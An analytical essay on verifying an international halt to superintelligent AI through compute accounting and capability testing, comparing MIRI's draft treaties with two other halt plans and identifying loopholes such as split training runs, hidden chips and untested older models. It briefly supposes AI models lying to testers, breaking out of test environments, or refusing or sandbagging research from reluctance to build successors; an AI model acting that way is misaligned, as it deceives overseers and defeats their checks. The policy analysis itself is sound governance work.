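# Capability Testing as a Means of Verifying an International Halt to Advanced AI

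## What halt proposals ask for and why they need verification

A halt proposal is a plan under which states agree to stop developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit until they can proceed safely. The limit is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an agreement needs verification, which means gathering evidence on whether each party keeps its obligations and judging that evidence. Inspectors could measure the computation used to make AI models, and they could test what the finished models can do. The plans published since 2024 would bind governments that do not trust one another, so it matters in practice how much each method can verify.

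In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed plan for a halt, then set out to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

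### Three plans for a halt

The earliest of the three plans is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), published on 7 October 2024 by ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from developing ASI for twenty years. Phase 1 would add international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not bring down the ban. In Phase 2, with the ban in place, scientists would develop a mature science of measuring intelligence and engineering methods for powerful AI that stays under human control. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, discusses the plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI also campaigns for national laws against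 ASI, and its *The Direct Institutional Plan* likewise has countries legislate at home first, then build pressure for a treaty.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the line earlier. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, according to the essay's website. The essay, dated 5 March 2025, calls on governments to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches or exceeds top human ability in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. He proposes oversight of the computation that goes into AI, hard caps on that computation, strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that tighten as risk rises. National governments could begin at once, with international agreements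 to follow. He sets no end date, but writes that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful systems, only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Until then, he wants developers to concentrate on "Tool AI", systems that can be very capable but don't combine all three properties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has produced two draft agreements for a halt. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The second, published two months later by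 Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other states would join. Both drafts would ban training AI models above a certain size and restrict research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing models.

The halt in the November draft could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, such as strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They concede that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They argue for planning a long halt because leaders can shorten it if the problem turns out to be easy.

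### Why a promise is not enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They regard ASI built anywhere as a threat to people everywhere, a point Scher also made in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, so the halt has to include every country capable of breaking it.

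Those countries would have reason to suspect one another. Scher and colleagues write that China would assume the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same of China. China might honour the agreement but be unable to check what American data centres are doing. If its leaders come to believe that the United States has a secret project, restarting their own programme begins to look prudent, because staying halted would let a rival build advanced AI first. American officials can follow the same reasoning, and they know that Chinese officials can too. The agreement may then collapse even though neither side has cheated.

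Governments are unlikely to be equally confident that ASI would kill everyone. A government that truly believed this would probably have no motive to build ASI in secret, but others might, and much of the temptation is to build advanced AI that falls short of ASI. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the race as a coordination problem because advanced AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals while trying to avoid the common disaster.

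False alarms could also be dangerous. The November draft allows states to respond to credible evidence of an ASI project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military operations against the facilities. A state that acted on a mistaken suspicion could start a war over a data centre that was complying with the halt. Verification therefore has to confirm compliance as well as detect violations, and MIRI lists it among the alternatives that should keep states from fighting.

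### Training, running, counting and testing

The plans would regulate several different activities, and much of the argument about verification turns on which of them an inspector can observe.

Training is any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. In pre-training, the first large run, a developer has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the prediction closer to the real word, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Post-training is any further training, such as putting the model through thousands of programming exercises and adjusting the parameters to favour the solutions that worked. Scher and colleagues also count as post-training any training of a model that existed before the agreement they propose, which would keep a party from using an old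 model to get a head start.

Inference means running a trained model. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the chips compute an answer without changing the model's parameters. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so an inspector who finds a hall full of busy machines still has to work out whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion of them per second in the number format that MIRI uses for counting. The November draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP, forbids post-training above 10²³ and forbids all training above 10²⁴. The limit on all training is strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴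 FLOP, four times the limit, for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year.

The draft would also limit hardware outside the monitored facilities to groups of at most sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardware limit makes illegally large training infeasibly slow, which seems fair for a full training run. The argument is less convincing for post-training, where the same chips would reach the limit of 10²³ in about 73 days, or in five months at half speed.

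Compute accounting means tracking AI chips and their use to establish how much computation went into each activity. Aguirre wants standard methods for measuring, reporting and certifying the computation used in training and inference. If an operator declared 10,000 chips and stated that they spent all of March answering customers' questions, inspectors could count the chips, compare the site's electricity use with the declaration, and rerun a sample of the declared work on their own machines to see whether the results match. MIRI's September draft includes power measurements and reruns of this kind.

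A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. A tester might build a small computer network with a known security hole and see whether the model can break in. The outcome depends partly on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. A model that fails with a one-line instruction may succeed once the tester gives it a tool for running code, a better prompt, fifty attempts or some extra training, so two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

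The two methods also differ in timing. An authority can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but it can only test a model that is at least partly trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they say nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance, so they regulate computation as an imperfect stand-in. They cite research which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce roughly what had once required 9 × 10²⁴. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models each year, which is one reason the draft restricts research and lets a technical body test new models when it reviews the limits.

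### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting data, such as camera footage of a server hall or meter readings of its power use. Verification is comparing that data with a party's obligations and judging whether the party has complied. In the case of the 10,000 chips, taking the meter readings is monitoring, and concluding that they do not fit the operator's account is part of verification. Enforcement is the parties' response to a violation, such as demanding that the operator surrender its chips or imposing sanctions on the state that sheltered it.

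In MIRI's November draft, the agreement's technical authority, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), does much of the monitoring, and the United States and China also verify compliance with their own intelligence services. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, responds to violations. The possible responses MIRI lists are extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, calls for sanctions and a recommendation that states take protective action.

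The separation is incomplete, however, because the CTB can itself order a pause in a declared training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities, and American or Chinese inspectors can refuse to let a run begin. A more serious problem is that Scher and colleagues require consensus for all the Council's proactive decisions, so a formal finding against China or the United States would presumably need that country's agreement. Each side's independent verification seems to be the remedy, since a government with its own evidence does not have to wait for the Council to accept it. The September draft, with its fifteen members and majority votes, would have avoided the deadlock, but both powers would have had to accept that they could be outvoted.

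Scher and colleagues point out that methods for verifying a halt can detect secret violations but do nothing to prevent open ones. To prevent open violations, they rely on export controls, economic pressure and, as a last resort, force.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, both called for a slower pace. The essay, written by six people including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for superintelligence to be developed over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global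 cooperation. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

Governments were less willing. President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, and by November the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. One expert thought that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some American lawmakers disagreed with Trump. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the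 industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The next day Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' appeals for restraint at the United Nations but said that the situation called for practical solutions.

An early-October working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in the training of new frontier models. During the pause, manufacturers would stop making chips capable of such training and produce "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the paper's authors, told Nautilus that these chips would run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones. Some verification would then move from data centres to chip factories, but training-capable chips already in use would still pose a problem.

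On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a trial waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei also called for US federal legislation, because he considers voluntary measures insufficient. Under his principles, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would have to test models, and a regulator could block the release of one that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Foreign governments would still need some way to confirm that American companies obeyed such a law.

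OpenAI's proposal of the same day is more directly relevant to testing. Its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold, Business Standard reported. To apply such a limit, a regulator would have to decide which abilities matter and measure them, because counting chips or FLOP alone would not be enough.

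## What counts as a prohibited capability

OpenAI's proposed limits would leave a regulator to decide which abilities matter, and anyone who drafts a halt faces the same decision. A prohibited capability is an ability that a plan forbids any AI system to have or anyone to develop. The three plans also forbid things that are not capabilities, such as certain acts by developers, their intentions, and some ways of building AI. This matters for verification because a capability evaluation measures only what a model can do. A tester might find in an afternoon that a model can write a computer virus, but an investigator would need documents, witnesses or intercepted messages to learn whether somebody means to use it.

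### MIRI's definition of superintelligence

Article II of the November draft by Scher and colleagues defines ASI as any AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Other descriptions of ASI usually compare it with humans across all cognitive tasks. Under the draft's capability-based definition, an AI that was worse than people at some tasks, such as writing poetry, would still qualify if it could plan and carry out that destruction.

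Nobody could test directly for artificial superintelligence (ASI). A tester could check whether a model finds security holes, keeps to a plan for weeks or gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but would then have to guess whether it could combine these skills while governments tried to stop it. The only conclusive proof would be a model doing so and causing a disaster. Even a perfect test would come late, because it would require a finished ASI.

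Article I forbids states from developing or deploying ASI, or seeking to, so it covers intentions as well as actions. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce ASI, it also forbids them from permitting activities that "materially advance" toward it. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans the use and transfer of such lasers but does not try to stop anyone from testing or accidentally making one. They want a halt to prevent the accidental creation of ASI too.

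The draft restricts "dangerous AI activities", meaning activities that substantially increase the risk that someone creates ASI, including the steps that lead up to it. Examples are training above the limits and research into much cheaper training. These are things people and companies do, and inspectors could discover many of them before a dangerous model exists.

### The presumption in Article II

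Suppose inspectors discover that a company has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The company's government says the model was meant for translation. To prove that the company was trying to build ASI, the other parties would need internal documents, a defector, or a finished model whose abilities everyone agreed on.

Article II removes the need for such proof. The parties are to assume that AI development was aimed at ASI if it violates the limits in Article IV and the CTB has not explicitly authorised it. Inspectors have to establish the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, neither of which depends on what the model can do.

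The presumption's practical effect seems to lie in Article XII, the clause on sanctions and force, which applies to activities aimed at developing ASI. Without the presumption, an accused state could admit to the training run and argue about its purpose. Scher and colleagues do not make this connection, but they defend numerical caps on similar grounds, arguing that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their precedent is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

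The presumption will sometimes be false, as it would be if the translation model really was one. The draft partly addresses this by allowing the CTB to grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A developer with a harmless purpose can therefore ask first, so it is reasonable to treat a failure to ask as suspicious. This reasoning is weaker for states that never joined, because treaties do not normally bind states that have not consented to them. Article XII nevertheless allows action against these states too.

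The wording leaves other questions open:

- **Rebuttal.** Article XI gives an accused party five days to provide clarification, but the draft does not say whether proof of an innocent purpose would defeat the presumption. A state might offer its model for testing, though a model's failure to show an ability is weaker evidence than its success.
- **Small breaches.** Article IV also requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete an unreported run of 5 × 10²² in about five weeks. If this violates "the limits", a careless university group would count as an ASI project.
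- **Hidden chips.** The presumption covers only Article IV. A state that hid 10,000 chips but trained nothing on them would breach Article V, and the other parties would still have to argue about its aim.

Negotiators could fix the problem of small breaches by tying the presumption to the draft's outright bans on large training and post-training runs.

### The four conditions in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* sets four safety conditions for Phase 0: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence to keep systems from reaching superhuman level at general tasks.

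Breaking out is the clearest of the four capabilities. A tester can put a model on an isolated network, plant a weakness in the barrier, and see whether the model reaches a machine it was not supposed to reach. The test can reveal the ability before it does any harm, as long as the tester's own barrier holds, but a model able to escape from a well-defended company might also escape from the test.

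The plan's wording makes improving other AIs a behaviour, so a model that could do this but never did would not break the rule. An inspector would therefore need to watch what laboratories do with their models. The policy that enforces the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. This exempts most ordinary software but covers nearly all the AI now discussed, because developers find the parameters of a system like ChatGPT by optimisation. Read strictly, the condition would forbid a developer to have one language model write practice problems for another, or grade its answers. MIRI's draft is more flexible about this kind of work. It lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and the CTB would keep a list of approved techniques for the larger training runs.

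The "found systems" definition also leaves a gap, because it would not cover a powerful AI that people wrote by hand. Scher and colleagues chose a much broader definition of AI, because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers toward new methods that fall outside it. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. Neither definition seems right yet, but erring on the broad side looks safer for a halt that may last decades.

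"Unbounded" is harder to interpret, but it most naturally describes a system whose makers cannot say in advance what it will and won't be able to do. That is a property of the system's design, and partly of its makers' knowledge. Tests could show that a system is unbounded if the results surprised its makers, but no number of tests could show that it is bounded, because that claim also covers untested situations. Showing that a system is bounded would require understanding how it works. Miotti and colleagues write that nobody can currently predict the intelligence of advanced AIs beforehand, so today's large language models would presumably count as unbounded.

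The limit on general intelligence covers a very large collection of capabilities. To enforce it by testing, an authority would need an agreed scale and a threshold for superhuman level. The plan leaves the science of measuring intelligence to Phase 2, so Phase 0 has to rely partly on a substitute such as computation.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre rejects "human-level AI" as a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and because AI already exceeds people at some things. He instead requires AGI to combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at top human level.

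Intelligence and generality are capabilities, and testers can observe both before harm occurs by setting hard problems in one subject and then in many. Autonomy is partly a capability and partly a matter of how people set a system up. A test can show whether a model is able to work for a week without help, but whether it does so depends on its operator. A chatbot that waits for a person after every reply has little independence. Someone could put the same model inside a program that feeds its output back to it, lets it run code and tells it to continue until the job is done. A tester who examined only the chatbot could underestimate how independently the model can work.

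In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that AI systems lagged in autonomy, including long-range planning, and that major companies were concentrating their resources on it. If a system's generality and intelligence are already high, its legal status depends mostly on its autonomy, part of which can change after training. It is also unclear what "top human" autonomy would mean, because human independence has no obvious scale comparable to exam results.

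The ban applies only to systems that score high on all three properties, so one low score keeps a system outside it. Aguirre's examples of the least problematic systems are an automated auction bidder, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Systems that combine two of the properties would need much more careful management. This scheme leaves room for a great deal of useful AI, but it also gives developers a reason to keep one score just below the line. Aguirre allows people to combine permitted tools into larger systems under human oversight. Such a combination could have all three properties even if none of its parts did, so inspectors would have to judge the whole system.

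### Three hard cases

The table gives the most plausible reading of each plan for three systems that do not fit the definitions neatly.

| System | MIRI's November draft | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at one task | Permits, but very large training runs need an exception | Permits, unless the task is something like hacking or AI design | Permits |
| Permitted model with powerful added tools | Permits, short of ASI | Forbids if it can break out or is superhuman at general tasks | Forbids once all three properties reach top human level |
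| Automates much of AI research | Forbids the restricted research, but not clearly the model | Forbids | Unclear, unless the model is also highly general |

All three plans would allow a superhuman Go program. Aguirre says the computation used by such narrow systems is well "within the Gates", and MIRI's draft encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. The plans differ when the single task is dangerous. A program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers could violate the second condition of *A Narrow Path*. Under Aguirre's scheme, it would be too narrow to fall in the forbidden zone, even if it worked autonomously. It would probably not count as ASI under Article II of MIRI's draft either, unless hacking were enough to destroy humanity. Governments would still need other laws against such a program, because a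 halt on superintelligence does not ban all dangerous software.

Tools are a bigger problem for MIRI's draft. Its training limits apply only when a model's parameters change, and its list of frontier methods expressly excludes prompting and similar methods. Giving an old model a better prompt, a web browser and a thousand attempts would therefore not break the training limits or trigger the presumption in Article II. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They do not think it feasible to stop people from using these models, because developers have openly released the parameters of many of them.

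The draft also restricts research as a backup, but its text is inconsistent about what the restrictions cover. Article VIII names improvements to training methods, while the commentary says that the ban must also cover better algorithms for inference. If the commentary prevails, publishing a much better way to run old models could be illegal even though using it is not. The other plans apply to the resulting system, so they can forbid an old model that new tools have made dangerous. However, inspectors would have to examine how people use models in a vast number of places to enforce that.

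The proposals differ most clearly on AI research. *A Narrow Path* prohibits AIs from improving AIs, whether or not they are good at anything else. Aguirre calls AI matching human AI researchers a critical threshold that would probably lead to runaway progress. But his definition of AGI doesn't mention this threshold, and a system that was excellent at AI research but little else would lack generality. Such a system may be impossible, since research involves reading, programming, planning and judgement, but the definition doesn't settle the matter. MIRI aims to stop progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, but its draft relies on training limits and research bans rather than adding that ability to the definition of ASI.

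### Precursor capabilities

Automated AI research is the most important precursor capability, an ability that appears before the forbidden one and makes it easier to reach. Banning precursors is attractive because testers can look for them while the systems are still manageable. Testers cannot safely ask a model to overthrow a government, but they can ask it to design a better training method, run the experiments and write up the results.

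Scher and colleagues give the strongest reason to draw a line at AIs that can do AI research. They think such AIs could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite experts whose median dates for reaching that point range from 2028 to 2033. Automated research could also severely weaken a compute limit. The computation needed for a given level of ability usually falls threefold each year. If automated researchers made three years of that progress in one, it would fall by a factor of 27, and a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A single advance can also bring a large saving. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

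A model that could substantially advance ASI research would make training limits insufficient, because the danger would come from running it. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing ASI substantially. That judgement already looks dated, because Anthropic's trial waiting period would be pointless if its models contributed nothing to developing the next ones.

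Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume, because an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that humans have. He concludes that regulators should concentrate more on other risks. His argument mainly concerns what an AI would choose to do for itself. A company can assign research to its model even if the model does not want a successor, unless the model is reluctant enough to refuse or do the work badly. A treaty could not rely on that reluctance as a safeguard.

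A more practical objection is that officials would write the rule badly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposes legal standards in this area for now, mainly out of doubt that policymakers could design them effectively. It adds that advanced AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. The doubt about drafting is reasonable. If a model writes nine-tenths of a laboratory's code while people choose every experiment, whether the laboratory has automated much of its research depends on whether one counts lines of code, hours of work saved or the speed of progress. The case for waiting until better AI can improve the rules is less persuasive, because the rule is meant to prevent the rapid progress that would produce that AI.

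A ban would also have a downside for safety, because an AI that can improve other AIs might be able to work on alignment too. Some companies hope to automate that research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve alignment, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, so relying on them would be a gamble. Someone who thinks alignment is easier could reasonably see the ban as the greater risk.

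If states want this red line, they have to decide what it forbids. They could prohibit training any model that passes a specified set of research tasks, but testers could check this only after the model existed. They could prohibit using models for such research, but verifying this would require access to laboratories' records and to what their chips are running. Or they could prohibit training aimed at research ability. Inspectors could look for such training in the training data, as MIRI's commentary suggests, but a model can also learn this ability from general training in programming and science.

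The first and third options would not cover existing models. If some of those models can already do the work, only a ban on use would apply to them, and the parties would need to monitor inference from the day the agreement began.

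## The testing body in MIRI's draft agreements

MIRI's November 2025 draft makes the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) responsible for testing AI models. The CTB can require tests of models trained under the agreement, but mostly not of models that already exist when the agreement begins. This is awkward because the existing models would include the strongest ones, some of which may already be able to help with AI research.

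### The Council and the technical body

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council begins with the United States and China and may later admit others. It appoints the CTB's head, sets policy, adopts a budget that its members pay for, and decides whether inspectors may visit a suspected site at short notice. It can invite other countries to join its debates without a vote. Each Council member can veto any CTB decision.

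The CTB's head, the Director-General, serves for four years and can serve a second term, unless the Council recalls him or her. Of the CTB's seven divisions, one tracks chips from the factory to the data centre and another checks how they are used. The rest control research, collect information from governments and whistleblowers, carry out technical reviews, and handle administration and legal questions. Scher and colleagues do not specify the reviewers' duties, but the article on testing is titled "Coalition Technical Body Reviews", so testing presumably falls to them. The draft sets no minimum number of tests or testers. The Director-General can disband divisions and the Council controls the money, so the amount of testing would depend largely on what the United States and China wanted.

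The CTB's right to test a model depends on the computation that went into it:

| What a developer does | Rule | Can the CTB require tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No |
| Trains a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | Yes |
| Trains an existing model further, with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval | Yes |
| Trains a new model above 10²⁴, or an existing one above 10²³ | Ban, unless the CTB grants an exception | Probably, as part of its oversight |
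| Runs an existing model without training it | No approval of the model | No |

Scher and colleagues chose 10²² partly because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They also consider models of that size harmless so far, but say somebody would need to keep watching in case this changed.

### One run, from report to emergency

Suppose a French company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the maximum. Training would take just under six days on 1,000 H100s, by Scher and colleagues' estimates.

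Before the run starts, France has to report it to the CTB, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The data may contain medical records or trade secrets, so CTB staff read it under supervision, if necessary at the training site, and the system logs their access. The CTB can refuse the run if the company shows them too little, and it agrees in advance which small changes the company may make during the run.

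American and Chinese inspectors then come to the data centre and check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of permitted methods. An unlisted method would be a reason to stop the run and evidence of forbidden research. Both countries' inspectors have to approve in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes without giving reasons, and the draft sets no deadline. A government could therefore block another country's harmless model by not answering.

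Once training begins, the CTB can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If testers found that a checkpoint from near the end of the run wrote programs as well as older models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have matched those models with a tenth of the computation. A reduction that large normally takes about two years of progress.

Article IV lets the CTB pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define this phrase, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that has not been written. "Behaviors" would presumably cover a model that lies to its testers, even if its abilities are modest. This power to pause is the only way a test result can directly stop anything under the draft. The CTB can also pause a whole class of runs, so one alarming checkpoint in France could stop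 similar projects in Texas and Shenzhen. The pause lasts until the CTB considers it safe to continue.

The testers would have to work fast. The French run would take about fourteen hours on 10,000 chips, and the company does not have to stop while the CTB examines a checkpoint. If the tests take a week, the model will be finished before the results arrive. American or Chinese inspectors could make their approval conditional on a stop at each checkpoint, but it would be better to put this requirement in the agreement.

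The same result could also lead to changes in the rules. Article XIII lets the CTB require tests of models from declared runs to help it decide whether the limits need revision. Normally, the Director-General proposes changes and either Council member can veto them. In an emergency, "where inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that may stay outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research.

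If the Director-General divided all the FLOP limits by ten, approval would start at 10²¹ FLOP and the ban on new models at 10²³. Sixteen H100s, the limit for unmonitored clusters, would then reach the ban in 73 days instead of two years. Restoring the two-year margin would require cutting the cluster limit to 1.6 H100s. Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, likewise argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to break down as limits fall. A test may therefore show that the world needs a lower limit that inspectors cannot enforce.

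The emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is too short for a change in the cluster limit. When the agreement begins, countries get 120 days to register and gather their chips, and one of the draft's appendices allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. No country could gather thousands of even smaller clusters before the change lapsed. Thirty days is more reasonable for the FLOP limits, which developers can obey at once.

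The emergency power is also unnecessary for gradual progress. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls by only about 9 per cent in thirty days, so the Council can wait for an ordinary proposal. The power is useful after a sudden jump like the one in the French example.

If the United States refuses to approve the lower limits, the old ones return. China's inspectors could still refuse every run above 10²² FLOP, in France or anywhere else. The French run would also stay paused, since the thirty-day period applies only to changes in the rules. But runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval, so they would become legal again without a report. Any emergency restrictions on research would also lapse.

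The need for consensus protects against short-term pressure to relax the rules, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. An agreement meant to last decades could instead let emergency restrictions stand unless both powers vote to remove them. But then an overcautious Director-General could impose restrictions that one government alone could keep in place.

### When a test changes nothing

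The French case is relatively easy because neither Council member owns the company. If the company were American, the United States might want the run to continue. A pause is a CTB decision, and each Council member can veto CTB decisions, so on a literal reading the United States could cancel the pause.

Chinese inspectors would have little recourse at that point. Article IV requires their approval before training starts but has no provision for withdrawing it later. China could demand an explanation under Article XI, but the United States would have five days to give one, nearly the whole length of a six-day run. The presumption that an illegal run is aimed at artificial superintelligence would not apply, because this run is approved and within the limits. Exempting pauses from the veto would close this gap, but each power would then have to accept that an international official could halt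 its companies' work.

Article IV allows the CTB to pause training, and Article XIII allows it to use test results when it revises the limits. Neither clearly lets it forbid people to run a model that has finished training and done alarmingly well in a test. If both governments agreed, they could treat the model's use as an activity that "materially advances" toward superintelligence, which Article I forbids. The Director-General could also widen the definition of restricted research to cover certain work done with the model, initially for thirty days. But if the model were dangerous because it could design pathogens, a rule about AI research would not address that danger.

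This omission fits the draft's approach, which is to stop training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run. If testers find such a model anyway, the agreement has partly failed, and the CTB would then most need the power to act. Even a temporary ban on releasing the model's parameters would help, since nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

### Models the CTB cannot demand

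Article XIII covers models that developers create "via declared training or post-training" within the limits. It does not cover a model completed before the agreement unless someone gives it further training that must be declared. This reading is supported by MIRI's May 2026 summary, which describes the article as permission to test new models.

The exclusion matters because older models would be the strongest ones for years. According to the summary, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, over ten times the agreement's limit for new models. Companies could keep running the older models without submitting them to the CTB.

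In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the CTB should follow progress in elicitation, because somebody could discover a prompting method that makes an old AI perform much better. To do that, the CTB has to be able to test old AIs. It can download the ones whose developers have released the parameters, and a government might test others through the products that companies sell. But a company that kept its best model private could refuse a request without breaking their own Article XIII.

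The CTB would also need the old models, because it could only tell whether training had become more efficient by comparing new models' scores with theirs. In the French example, the testers noticed the saving only because they knew how well the older models wrote programs. The simplest solution would be to require owners to submit every model above 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins.

MIRI's suggested path to an agreement could supply some of this information. In one preparatory stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe what the systems are for, what they can do and what hardware they run on, but would omit parameters and algorithms. Scher and colleagues present this path as one hypothetical route. The reports would be a weaker baseline than the CTB's own tests because they would depend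 on what each government chose to disclose.

Models below 10²² FLOP also escape testing, but this is less serious because if tests showed that models just above the threshold had become dangerous, the CTB would have good reason to suspect those just below it. However, the draft leaves open whether successive training runs on the same model add up, so a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting the training into smaller runs. A laboratory with sixteen H100s could train a model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in under a week. After ten such runs, over about two months, the model would have received 9 × 10²² FLOP, and the laboratory would never have reported anything. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the threshold to a model's total training.

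Testers might need permission for some of their own work. Training a model further to bring out its best performance counts as a training run under the draft's definition. Article IV allows exceptions for activities including safety evaluations to be granted by the CTB, which could therefore authorise tests that would otherwise break the limits. Either Council member could veto such an exception.

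### Who sees the results

Under Article XIII, CTB officials conduct the tests at their own facilities or in monitored data centres. They may tell governments which tests they ran and may summarize the results. A government gets access to a model from another country only if the owner agrees. The Director-General can release details to governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

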